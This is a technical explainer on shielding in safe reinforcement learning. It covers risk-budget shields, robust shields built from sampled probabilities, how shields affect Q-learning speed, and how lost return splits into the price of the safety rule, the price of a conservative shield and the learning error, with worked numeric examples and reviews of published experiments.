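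In the risky version of the invented example, a fall has probability 0.005 on the detour, 0.01 on the path and 0.1 on the edge, and the average rewards are 5, 8 and 9 respectively. Suppose the risk threshold is 0.05. If a shield permits the edge in s1, the agent can take it every time and fall with probability 0.1. A shield that guarantees the risk stays within the threshold therefore has to block the edge, and the agent earns 8 from s1, or 7.2 from s0.

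An agent that takes the edge with probability x and the path otherwise has a risk of 0.01 + 0.09x, which stays within the threshold for x up to 4/9. With x = 4/9 it earns 8.44 from s1 and 7.6 from s0, and no policy within the threshold earns more. The table compares returns from s0 at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Best policy without randomising | Return | Best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
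| 0.005 | stop | 6 | go half of the time, then path | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | go, path | 7.2 | go, path | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | go, path | 7.2 | go, edge with probability 4/9 | 7.6 |
| 0.09 | go, path | 7.2 | go, edge with probability 8/9 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | go, edge | 8.1 | go, edge | 8.1 |

The best policy may also need memory. Suppose that at every step an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or take a job, which gives a reward of 1 and causes an accident with probability 0.1. An accident ends the run, the probability of ever having one must be at most 0.1, and γ = 0.9. The best policy takes a job at the first step and then waits forever, for a return of 1. A memoryless policy that takes the job with any positive probability will eventually have an accident, so the only acceptable memoryless policy always waits, and its return is 0.

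A single random choice at the start is not enough either when rewards are discounted. Suppose an agent decides at the start, with probability 0.1, to take jobs until it has an accident, and otherwise never works. Its risk is also 0.1, but it earns only about 0.53. Without discounting it would earn 1, like the best policy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for undiscounted rewards, some optimal policy needs only one random choice at the start, between at most two deterministic policies that remember only the state of the safety automaton. The proof assumes that every policy's total reward is finite and that an optimal policy exists. The result fails with discounting because early rewards count for more, while an accident counts the same whenever it happens, so the agent should take its risks early.

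### A risk budget for every state

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds both randomisation and memory into the shielded MDP. The method needs the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards. It first computes β(s) for every state s, which equals or slightly exceeds the smallest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from s.

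A state of the new MDP is a pair (s, q). The risk budget q, between β(s) and 1, is the probability of violation that the agent may still incur from s on. The first budget is the threshold. Each step then has three parts:

1. The agent declares a budget α(s′) for every state s′, which must be at least β(s′). A state that breaks the rule always has budget 1.
2. The agent picks a mixture of actions, under which the declared budgets must average at most q. If the mixture takes action a with probability xₐ, the condition is Σ xₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q.
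3. The environment moves to some s′, and the agent continues there with the budget α(s′).

In s1 with q = 0.05, the agent declares 1 for a fall and 0 for a safe ending. The average declared budget is then just the probability of falling. All mixtures of the three actions form a triangle with one pure action at each corner, and the condition cuts off the corner that belongs to the edge. This leaves a polytope, a region with flat sides, whose corners are:

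| Corner | Risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| detour | 0.005 | 5 |
| path | 0.01 | 8 |
| edge 4/9, path 5/9 | 0.05 | 8.44 |
| edge 9/19, detour 10/19 | 0.05 | 6.89 |

Once the agent has fixed its declaration, its expected return is linear in the mixture, so one of the corners is always best. The shield therefore offers only the corners. There are finitely many, and each mixes at most two actions.

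In s0 the agent declares 0.05 for s1 and goes. If it declared 0.1, it could take the edge in s1 every time, but it could go in s0 with probability only 1/2 and would earn 7.05 instead of 7.6.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy of the new MDP violates the rule with probability at most the threshold. Such a policy may still use the budget as its memory. The proof shows by induction that the risk of a violation within n steps never exceeds the budget. For n = 0, an agent in a state that does not break the rule has a risk of 0. The risk within n + 1 steps is the average, over the next states, of the risk within n steps. Each of these risks is at most the budget declared for that state, and the declared budgets average at most q, the current budget. The bound holds for every n, so it holds for the whole run.

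The method needs an upper bound on the least risk because an estimate that is too low can leave the agent with no allowed action. If β(s1) were set to 0.003 when the true minimum is 0.005, the agent could arrive in s1 with a budget of 0.003, which no action there satisfies. Ordinary value iteration approaches the least risk from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. The bound must be inductive, meaning that in every state s some action keeps the average of β over the next states at or below β(s). The agent can then always declare β and take that action.

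The optimality theorem has three parts:

1. For every inductive upper bound β, the new MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. It makes one fixed choice of declaration and mixture in each pair (s, q), although executing the mixture still involves chance.
2. If β equals the least risk exactly, this policy earns the safe optimum, the highest return of all policies within the threshold, including those that randomise and remember the whole past.
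3. If Slater's condition holds, which means that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold, the return approaches the safe optimum as β approaches the least risk.

For the second part, suppose that for any policy within the threshold, the risk declared for each next state is the policy's own risk from that state. These declared risks average to the policy's present risk, so the shield permits the policy and its return does not change. No policy within the threshold can therefore have a higher return than the optimum of the new MDP.

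A small error in β lowers the return only slightly in the example. If the program computes the risk after a safe ending as 0.001 instead of 0, the agent can take the edge with probability 0.434 instead of 0.444, and its return falls from 7.6 to 7.59. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on such losses. Here the bound is 3.6, several hundred times the actual loss. Slater's condition excludes the case where the threshold equals the lowest achievable risk from the start. In that case, any overestimate of the risk would exceed the threshold, and no shield would exist.

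### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

The budget shield appears to be both strongly safe and strongly permissive. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, which rules out that combination only for shields that decide from the history and the proposed choice. Heck and colleagues trace the difficulty to the shield observing one path, while the probability of a violation depends on the whole tree of possible runs. A declaration gives the shield the missing information about the other branches.

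In the two-branch MDP, left and right are equally likely and the threshold is 0.5. The policy that grabs only on the left declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5. The policy that grabs only on the right declares the reverse. A policy that grabs on both sides would have to declare 1 for each, which averages 1, so the shield rejects it before the agent reaches either branch.

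Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield allowing two policies must allow every policy whose possible histories each fit one of the two. Grabbing on both sides is such a policy, because each of its histories fits one of the two one-sided policies. With budgets, the history includes the declaration, and no permitted declaration gives both sides a budget of 1.

This explanation comes from comparing the definitions. The budget shield is older than the theorem, and *Robust Shielding*, which extends the shield, does not cite the theorem.

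Unlike ordinary shields, which work with any agent, the budget shield requires an agent that declares budgets. To add it to a finished policy, an engineer must therefore first compute that policy's risk from every state.

### Experiments with known probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a neural network's choices directly instead of learning a Q-table. The number of corners changes with the declaration, so they let the network pick an ordered pair of actions. If the first action alone is within the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second is within the budget, the shield mixes the two and gives the first the largest share the budget allows. In s1, "edge, path" gives a mixture with 4/9 edge, while "path, edge" gives the path alone.

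They tested the method in six simulated environments with 81 to about 100,000 states and risk thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05. In four of them, the agent had to reach a target on a grid without stepping on a bomb or into lava, and its moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. In another, it had to keep a data buffer from running empty without using fast downloads too often. The last was a version of Pac-Man. The budget shield kept the risk within the threshold throughout training in all six. On the grids, the return reached or almost reached 1, the reward for arriving at a target.

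The other methods were PPO without a shield, PPO with a penalty that adapts during training, and constrained policy optimization. The last two mostly learned to respect the threshold, but neither optimized the reward in every environment. With the threshold relaxed to 0.5, constrained policy optimization found the best policy on the smallest grid and for the buffer, though more slowly than the shielded agent. In the other environments of this second test, neither method converged within a million steps.

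These results are good evidence that the shield keeps its guarantee and that a network can learn to use budgets, but weaker evidence of optimality. On the grids, a careful agent can earn almost the maximum, so the threshold lowers the return only slightly and a mixture like 4/9 edge gains little. The buffer has a trade-off between safety and reward, but the paper does not report the best achievable return, which a linear program could have computed with only 462 states.

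### Learning the risks as well

The method just described needs the exact transition probabilities for safety. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops this requirement. Its constraint limits the expected discounted cost, where every unsafe event adds to the cost. The agent learns a critic, an estimate of the lowest cost it can still achieve after each action, and the shield uses this estimate in place of β.

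At each step the agent proposes a mixture of actions and a budget for each. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average of these budgets then exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. Suppose the agent is in s1 with a budget of 0.05 and proposes the edge every time. The shield replaces the edge with the detour in 10 out of 19 cases, and the agent earns 6.89. If the agent instead learns to propose the edge with probability 4/9 and the path with probability 5/9, the shield leaves the mixture unchanged and the agent earns 8.44.

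If the critic is wrong by at most Δ for any action, the expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ′), where γ′ is the discount factor for costs. With γ′ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the excess can reach 2, a fifth of the limit of 10 used in most of the experiments. With Δ = 0.05, it can reach 10. A limit on discounted cost is also weaker than a limit on the probability of violation, because later accidents count for less. With γ′ = 0.99, an accident after 100 steps counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

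The optimality theorem for ProSh covers only deterministic environments. Without the transition probabilities, ProSh cannot check an arbitrary division of the budget, so it gives every next state its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. In the two-branch MDP, both sides therefore receive a budget of 0.5, and the agent may grab half the time on each. With the same rewards as before, it earns 3.15 instead of the safe optimum of 4.5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning another function that estimates where risk is most worth taking.

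Q-learning suits this method's critic because the critic is a table over the original states and actions and does not include the budget. The paper notes that, with enough exploration, Δ goes to zero by the classical theorem. Such exploration requires trying the dangerous actions repeatedly, which a positive budget allows to a limited extent. For example, an agent with a budget of 0.05 may take the edge in up to 9/19 of its visits to s1. The guarantee is weakest early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

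The experiments used neural networks on six tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout in the two tasks that limit a robot's speed, and after a few steps in the two tasks where a robot drives in a circle. In the two tasks where the robot must reach a goal among hazards, its average cost was near or below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. On these goal tasks, the competing method PPO-Saute was safer but earned almost no reward, while other methods earned more than ProSh but exceeded the limit. We can't tell how far the theorem accounts for ProSh's performance, because the paper reports costs and rewards but not the critic's error.

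### Estimating the probabilities from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also starts without the transition probabilities, but it aims for a guarantee before the agent begins to learn. The program tries every action in every state many times in a simulator. It uses the counts to compute an interval for each transition probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion. The shield then requires the declared budgets to average at most q even for the worst probabilities in these intervals.

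The risky example shows how return recovers as data accumulate. Assume that the samples contain falls in exactly the true proportions, that each interval has 95% confidence, and that the program is given the fact that stopping carries no risk. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield then permits the following policies.

| Samples per action | Highest plausible risk of path, edge | Best permitted policy | Return | True risk |
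|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.054, 0.176 | go in 92% of runs, path | 7.10 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.018, 0.120 | go, edge in 31% | 7.48 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.012, 0.106 | go, edge in 40% | 7.56 | 0.046 |
| exact probabilities | 0.010, 0.100 | go, edge in 44% | 7.60 | 0.050 |

The paper calls its shield "sound and optimal" and defines both properties relative to the intervals. Soundness means that every permitted policy meets the threshold for all probabilities in the intervals. Optimality means that for every policy that does so, some permitted policy earns at least as much, up to a stated error. The shield therefore still blocks policies that meet the threshold in the real environment but not for every probability in the intervals, such as taking the edge in 44% of runs after 1,000 samples.

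If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, the safety guarantee also holds in the real environment. A separate bound on the return lost relative to the real safe optimum depends on η, the largest distance between the true probabilities and any in the intervals, and on the margin by which some policy stays below the threshold. With a margin of 0.04, γ = 0.9 and no other errors, the bound is 92% of the largest possible difference between two returns for η = 0.01, 45% for η = 0.001 and 10% for η = 0.0001. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so each tenfold reduction in η takes about 100 times as much data. The bound proves that the loss vanishes as the data grows, but it is too loose to predict the return at realistic sample sizes.

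The paper's experiments used two versions each of the buffer, a bomb grid and Pac-Man. The program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and aimed for 95% confidence overall. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. With more samples, the reward rose close to that of a shield built from the exact probabilities. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more at small sample sizes, but frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met that level in every test, but each test used only 15 episodes, and an agent with a true risk of 10% per episode would finish 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five.

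The abstraction is the first of two features of the method that can reduce return even with unlimited data. Left and right in the two-branch MDP differ only in reward, so an abstraction built for safety may merge them. The agent then has to declare the same budget for both and earns 3.15 instead of 4.5. The optimality theorem excludes this case by assuming that each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to only one real history. Pac-Man satisfies the assumption because the player's route determines which coins remain. One buffer task violates it because its abstraction omits the buffer's random contents.

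The second is a shortcut in the program, which adds the same margin to the minimum budget of every next state instead of searching over all declarations. The paper acknowledges that this is conservative. In the two-branch MDP, it again gives each side 0.5 and yields a return of 3.15.

### Budgets in a Q-table

The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply directly to the new MDP. Budgets and declarations are real numbers, so there are infinitely many state-action pairs, and the agent cannot update each one infinitely often. The Bellman operator is still a contraction and an optimal policy still exists, but a table cannot store values for all the pairs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on their shielded MDP, but that its larger state and action spaces may slow convergence.

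Restricting budgets to a grid, such as multiples of 0.02, would make the new MDP finite, so the theorem would apply. The program must never round a budget up, because each rounding could add risk. The grid must also include the minimum budget β(s) of every state, since otherwise the safest action could be unavailable.

The return lost to the grid depends on whether the agent may randomize its declarations. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the nearest grid levels are 0.04 and 0.06. In the 2025 version, each declaration must fit the budget on its own, so the agent declares 0.04 for s1 and earns 7.5, 0.1 less than the safe optimum. In *Robust Shielding*, the agent may choose its declaration at random, and only the average has to fit the budget. It declares 0.04 or 0.06 with equal probability and earns the safe optimum of 7.6.

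With random declarations, a grid loses return only where the curve of best return against budget bends between two levels. This curve is concave, so extra budget adds less return as the budget grows. Between two levels, the grid replaces the curve with a straight line. In the example, the curve for s1 bends at 0.01, the budget that lets the agent take the path every time. With a threshold of 0.008, the best policy goes in 80% of runs and earns 6.96. If the grid for s1 has no level between its minimum of 0.005 and 0.02, the best the agent can do is go in 40% of runs with a budget of 0.02, which earns 6.52. Adding the level 0.01 removes the loss. In general, if the straight lines are never more than g below the curves, the optimal values on the grid are within γg/(1 − γ) of the true ones.

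A fine grid makes the table very large. For example, multiples of 0.02 from 0 to 1 give 51 levels. In a grid world where a slip can send the agent to any of four cells, a single action then has 51⁴ possible declarations, or about 6.8 million. Adding the same surplus to every next state, as ProSh does, replaces these with one number per action, but in the two-branch MDP it reduces the return by 30%.

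## Does a shield make Q-learning faster or slower?

A shield can speed up Q-learning by removing actions that the agent would otherwise have to try and by preventing accidents that end episodes early. It can also slow learning, because its memory adds states to the Q-table and the safe route to the reward may be long and hard to find by chance. In most published comparisons, the shielded agent learned at least as fast as the unshielded one, but few of these comparisons isolate the shield's effect and many use only a few training runs.

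### The size of the table

The convergence theorem does not say how long learning takes. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, bound the time for tabular Q-learning with rewards between 0 and 1. In their basic setting, a simulator supplies one sampled step for every state-action pair in each round. With high probability, every table entry is within ε of its true value after about

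(number of state-action pairs) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples, leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors. They also construct an MDP with four states and two actions that shows that the power of 4 cannot be lowered for Q-learning.

An environment with 1,000 states and five actions in each has 5,000 state-action pairs. A memoryless shield that permits three actions per state reduces this to 3,000. If the shield has four states of its own, the table can grow to 1,000 × 4 × 3 = 12,000 pairs, 2.4 times as many as without a shield. This increases the bound as much as requiring Q-values 1.55 times as accurate would.

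The agent needs correct values only for the pairs it can reach, so 12,000 is an upper limit. Under the bomb rule, the shield's step count is zero unless the robot is standing on a bomb. If the shield's memory varies in only 50 of the 1,000 states, the agent can reach at most 950 × 3 + 50 × 4 × 3 = 3,450 pairs. States outside the winning region can also be excluded.

The comparison with 5,000 pairs is also too favorable to the unshielded learner. If it has to learn the same rule from penalties, it needs the same memory, because otherwise the penalty for staying on a bomb seems random. It then has 1,000 × 4 × 5 = 20,000 pairs. A post-posed shield also leaves the learner with all 20,000 pairs, although a blocked proposal can update two entries at once.

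Blocked entries can also slow learning through overestimation. In the four-state MDP of Li and colleagues, the agent can choose between two identical actions, and the larger of their two noisy value estimates is on average too high. A post-posed shield creates such duplicates whenever the learner credits the outcome to the action it proposed. Suppose the shield replaces the edge with the path, whose true value is 8, and each of the two entries is too high or too low by 1, independently and with equal probability. Their maximum is then 9 three times out of four and 7 otherwise, so it averages 8.5. The error vanishes in the limit, and it is smaller if the learner updates both entries from the same steps. A mask avoids the error by removing the duplicate.

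### How often the agent reaches each pair

A real agent cannot sample every pair in each round. For an agent that learns from one continuing run with a fixed exploring policy, Li and colleagues replace the number of pairs with 1/μ, where μ is the share of time the agent spends on the pair it visits least. They also add a term for the time it takes until the starting point has little effect on which pairs the agent visits. A shield that closes most of the links between two parts of an environment can therefore slow learning even though it makes the table smaller.

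Two invented cases show how large the effect of visits can be. In both, the agent receives a reward only at the goal, and its Q-table starts at zero. All its Q-values stay at zero until it first reaches the goal, so until then it chooses actions at random.

In the first case, the agent must walk along a ledge of ten steps. At each step it can move on or step off, which ends the run. An unshielded agent takes 2,046 steps on average to first reach the end, because it must choose correctly ten times in a row. A shield that blocks stepping off reduces this to ten. Much of this advantage disappears if the agent loses a point for each fall. The unshielded agent then tries each fatal move at most once, provided it explores only by breaking ties at random, and reaches the end after about 38 steps and five falls.

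In the second case, a direct route to the goal takes three moves and a detour takes ten. The first move selects the route, and at each later step the agent chooses whether to continue or return to the start. The direct route carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fall, which is too small to affect the average number of steps, but a zero-risk shield still blocks the route. The agent first reaches the goal after about 22 steps on average without the shield and 1,534 with it.

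The second shield slows learning, although it removes a choice and adds no memory. The reward also takes longer to affect the choice at the start, because information moves back through the table one step per visit.

### The experiments that introduced shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four domains: a robot in two grid worlds, a self-driving car, the game Seaquest and the hot-water tank.

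| Task | Learner | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | tabular Q-learning | learned faster |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | tabular Q-learning | one version found the best path |
| Car driving round a block | deep Q-network | learned faster |
| Seaquest | deep Q-network | about the same score |
| Hot-water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | same optimum, reached much sooner |

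In the grids, the robot received a reward for completing a round of coloured regions in a fixed order and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. In the smaller grid, a post-posed shield that accepted rankings of three actions learned faster than an unshielded agent. An unshielded agent with large penalties learned no faster and never reached the highest score.

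At each step, the car moved 3 pixels in a 480-by-480-pixel square and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Each crash brought a penalty and a restart, so the unshielded network repeatedly lost the rest of its run, as in the ledge example.

SARSA, the second learner on the tank task, is a variant of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes instead of the highest value among the possible next actions. The tank's energy use had several local minima, and the shield probably helped here by enforcing the three-second rule. A random explorer that can flip the valve every second tends to reverse its actions, while one that must hold each setting covers a wider range of water levels.

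Alshiekh and colleagues do not say how many runs they used to produce their curves. The curves also show the reward collected during training, which includes penalties for violations. An unshielded agent can therefore look slower even if its Q-table is equally good, because it still breaks the rule when it explores. To compare learning speed alone, one would test each agent's greedy policy at regular intervals with the same shield on.

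### Equal limits, unequal results

In the larger grid, only the agent with three-action rankings and no penalties found the shortest path. In theory, an agent that proposes single actions and credits them with the received reward converges to the same shielded optimum. The results are compatible because the theorem assumes unlimited training and step sizes that shrink in the right way, while an experiment has finitely many episodes and often a constant step size.

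How long an agent keeps following a suboptimal path depends on how it explores. Suppose it knows one route, and a shortcut leaves that route and rejoins it after four moves. The agent has four actions and picks one at random in 10% of its steps, so it makes any particular unplanned move with probability 0.025. If the greedy action after each such move leads back to the old route, the agent has to make all four moves by chance to discover the shortcut, which happens about once in 2.6 million passes. The theorem covers this agent, but an ordinary experiment would be too short to show convergence.

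Ranking actions and making the extra updates that come with it can speed up learning without changing the best return. Penalties may change what Q-learning converges to, so for the versions with penalties the experiment cannot distinguish slow learning from convergence to the wrong limit.

### A shield built for speed

A designer can also block actions just because they waste time. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, call an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the optimal return, whether or not it is dangerous. Their shield blocks both unsafe and non-permissible actions. The designer writes simple conditions for some states and leaves the rest to learning, so the method doesn't require modeling the environment or solving a game.

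They assume that the environment is deterministic and that every unsafe action ends the run with the lowest possible reward. They conclude that unsafe actions are never optimal, so the shield does not lower the optimal return. This doesn't follow when ordinary steps have negative rewards. If each step gives a reward of −0.9, an accident gives −1 and γ = 0.9, continuing forever has a return of −9 and an immediate accident has a return of −1, so the optimal policy is to have the accident immediately. The rewards in their three test environments do not cause this problem.

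In CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, the shield blocks the push that would tip the pole further when the pole leans by more than 3 degrees and is still tipping. In a driving simulator, the shield blocks steering towards the nearer edge once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to that edge. In the game FlappyBird, it blocks flapping above the gap between two pipes and gliding below it. The CartPole and FlappyBird agents used double deep Q-learning, which uses a second network to reduce overestimation. The driving agent used DDPG, a related method for continuous actions. Each method ran five times per environment.

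| Environment | Episodes with the shield | Episodes without |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | not converged after 500 |
| Driving | 40 | struggled to find a solution |
| FlappyBird | 1,550 | 1,750 |

The gap of 200 episodes in FlappyBird saved more than 20 hours of computing. But the shields also contain advice on how to play. In CartPole, for example, the rule gives the correct push whenever the pole is close to falling, so the agent only has to learn the easier situations. The speed-up therefore reflects this advice as much as the added safety. The shield also does not guarantee safety in the sense of a winning region, because it checks one action at a time and may let the agent reach a state from which failure is certain.

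Politowicz and colleagues also tested a shield in the style of Alshiekh and colleagues, which credits the outcome to the action the agent originally proposed. In CartPole, it started better than their own shield but then learned more slowly. In the driving task, which they had to simplify to five steering actions for this shield, its best performance was lower than that of their own. It failed to solve FlappyBird. They attribute these results to crediting the wrong action, which they say leads to suboptimal returns.

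This explanation is wrong in the limit for tabular Q-learning, because updates that use the received reward converge to the shielded optimum as long as the shield stays on. It may still be right for a network trained for a few hundred episodes. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the two methods use different shields as well as different updates.

Another competitor used a given model to simulate each action and rejected actions for which every simulated run ended badly. It learned FlappyBird faster than any other method at first, but levelled off at a lower score than even the unshielded network.

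### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learner fixed and varied the rule. A deep Q-network controlled a mine pump. One rule required the pump to run after the water was high, and the other required it to stay off after methane appeared. They trained each version for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds.

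The final training reward was −883 without a shield and −807 with a shield that enforced both rules. Of the two shields that enforced a single rule, one reached −816 and the other −882, no better than no shield. The paper's table and appendix are inconsistent about which of these two shields is which. The learning curves split into the same two groups, and Georgescu and colleagues attribute the faster group's advantage to the rule about high water, which agrees with what the reward encourages. A rule does little to speed up learning if it blocks only actions the learner would soon abandon anyway, or if it rarely matters for the reward.

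They also trained agents on Seaquest, using PPO instead of Q-learning, for 10 million steps with five seeds per version. The unshielded agent avoided running out of oxygen in only 19% of its episodes and scored 142 on average. With a shield that considered both oxygen and depth, the score was 224. A cruder shield that considered only oxygen reached 377, although it blocked more than necessary. The best return possible under a more permissive shield is at least as high as under a stricter one, but here the more permissive shield did not lead to better learning within 10 million steps. The 2017 experiment on the same game found no such gain from a shield, but it used a different learner, different rules and a different length of training.

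*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares shields at several risk thresholds with unshielded training in two small grid worlds, averaging five runs per setting. In a world with slippery floors and lava, the shielded agents earned a high reward early, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In the other, an adversary chases the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, while the shielded agent quickly learned the way to the goal because it did not have to discover how to avoid capture.

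Shields do not always help the agent reach its goal. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses a modified version of MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With SARSA and 30 seeds, a shield raised the number of fully safe runs from 9 to 30, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. The shield may have blocked swings that build up speed, but a difference of three runs could easily be chance. The paper presents its return curves, for SARSA and a deep Q-network, as evidence against a large loss of return, not as a statistical comparison of learning speed.

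### The steps spent on the shield

None of these counts includes the work of building the shield. If the engineer knows the rule and a coarse model, as in the water tank, computing the shield takes seconds and uses no experience. Building a shield from data can take more experience than learning does. With 1,000 samples for each of the 5,000 pairs in the earlier count, the method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* would need 5 million simulated steps before the agent starts learning. An unshielded Q-learner could use the same 5 million steps to learn, and in a simulator its accidents would harm no one. If the rule depends on only a few features of the state, the program that builds the shield can sample a much smaller abstraction.

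## What does the lost return say about safety and optimality?

A trained agent under a shield usually earns less than the unshielded optimum. The difference is the sum of three parts:

- the price of the safety requirement: unshielded optimum − safe optimum
- the price of a conservative shield: safe optimum − shielded optimum
- the learning error: shielded optimum − achieved return

In the invented example with the edge, the best possible return is 8.1 without the safety requirement, 7.2 with it, and 6 under the coarse shield. The safety requirement therefore lowers the return by 0.9, and the shield's conservatism lowers it by another 1.2. A fully trained agent stops in s0 and earns 6, so its learning error is 0. An agent that still goes to s1 and takes the detour earns 4.5, so its learning error is 1.5 and its total loss is 3.6.

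For a given environment and its rewards, the chosen safety rule and threshold determine how much return the safety requirement takes away. Every agent that follows the rule loses at least this much. The additional return lost to a conservative shield is not needed to satisfy the rule, so a better model or a finer shield can reduce this loss while the agent still follows the rule. The learning error shrinks with training unless the program has a fault, such as including blocked actions in the maximum, which can make the error of 1.5 permanent.

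The price of the shield can also be negative. With the faulty abstraction that omits the fall from the edge, the shielded optimum is 8.1. The price of the shield is therefore −0.9 and the total loss is 0, but the agent breaks the rule.

### Why the total is not enough

In each of the following cases the agent stops in s0 and earns 6, so the total loss is 2.1.

| Rule and shield | Agent | Price of the rule | Price of the shield | Learning error |
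|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never fall", coarse shield | fully trained | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| "Never fall", exact shield | has not yet discovered the path | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "Never enter s1", exact shield | fully trained | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that reports only the 2.1 does not show which remedy would work. A better abstraction helps in the first row, and more exploration helps in the second. In the third row, the agent can get a higher return only under a different rule.

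To separate the parts of the lost return, the experimenter needs all three optima. In a small MDP with known probabilities and rewards, a program can compute them. In a larger one, the experimenter has to train reference agents: one without a shield, one under a shield computed from the exact model, and one under the tested shield with a much larger training budget. Each reference agent has some learning error, so its return is only a lower bound on the corresponding optimum.

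Published experiments rarely include the full set of comparisons. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares its shields with one computed from the true probabilities, using the same learner. The gap between them estimates the return lost because data is limited. It includes no unshielded agent, so the return lost to the threshold itself remains unknown. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares shielded agents with an unshielded one, which measures only the total loss.

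The bridge-crossing tasks of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show how a learning error can be mistaken for return lost to safety. An agent that ignores safety should go straight up, and the unshielded agent learned this at once. The shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way round the lava, which took much longer, but it reached almost the full return. If the researchers had stopped training when the unshielded agent converged, they would have measured a large loss, almost entirely due to unfinished learning.

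The unit of training time affects comparisons between shielded and unshielded agents. Könighofer and colleagues trained all their Snake agents for the same number of steps, because shielded games last longer early in training and an equal number of games would have favoured the shielded agents.

Researchers also commonly add a shield to a trained agent and measure the drop in return. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), agents trained without a filter lost return when the researchers switched one on, while agents trained with it earned as much or more with it on. The drop combines all three parts: return that depended on breaking the constraints, return that may be lost because the filter blocks actions needlessly, and return that the agent could recover by training under the filter.

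### A bound on the loss

The original Q-values give an upper limit on the price of the rule and the price of the shield together. Let x = (s, q) again be a pair of environment state and shield state. The one-step loss at x is

ℓ(x) = max Q∗(s, a) − max Q∗(s, b),

where a runs over all actions and b over the permitted ones. It measures how much the agent gives up if it must choose a permitted action now but may act freely afterwards. Let L be the largest one-step loss in any pair that the agent can reach under the shield. Then

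unshielded optimum − shielded optimum ≤ L / (1 − γ).

For the proof, consider the policy that always takes the permitted action b with the largest Q∗(s, b). Let D(x) be the amount by which its return from x falls short of V∗(s), the best unshielded return from s. By the definition of the one-step loss, V∗(s) = ℓ(x) + Q∗(s, b). Both Q∗(s, b) and the policy's own return consist of the reward r(s, b) plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves

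D(x) = ℓ(x) + γ Σ p′(x′ | x, b) · D(x′).

If D is the largest of the D(x), then D ≤ L + γD, so D ≤ L / (1 − γ). The best permitted policy earns at least as much as this one, so the same bound applies to its loss. If a trained agent has a learning error of at most ε, its total loss is at most L / (1 − γ) + ε.

An engineer who has solved the unshielded problem in a simulator can use this to compare many candidate shields without training an agent under each. In the example, however, the limits are far too high:

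| Shield | Largest one-step loss | Bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9 − 8 = 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Coarse | 9 − 5 = 4 | 40 | 2.1 |

No run in the example can return more than 9, so neither bound rules out any possible loss. One reason is that the bound counts the largest loss at every step forever, but the agent chooses in s1 at most once. Applying the equation for D(x) repeatedly shows that the policy's exact loss is the expected sum of γᵗ ℓ(xₜ) over the steps t of the run. Under the exact shield this sum is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the true loss.

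Under the coarse shield, the sum is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which still exceeds the true loss. The policy in the proof follows the original Q-values, so it goes and ends up on the detour, as an agent trained without the shield does, while the best permitted policy stops.

The bound is exact in some cases. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever, and the shield blocks an action with reward 1 per step but permits one with reward 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the one-step loss is 0.5 and the bound is 5. The true loss is also 5, since the agent's discounted return is 5 instead of 10.

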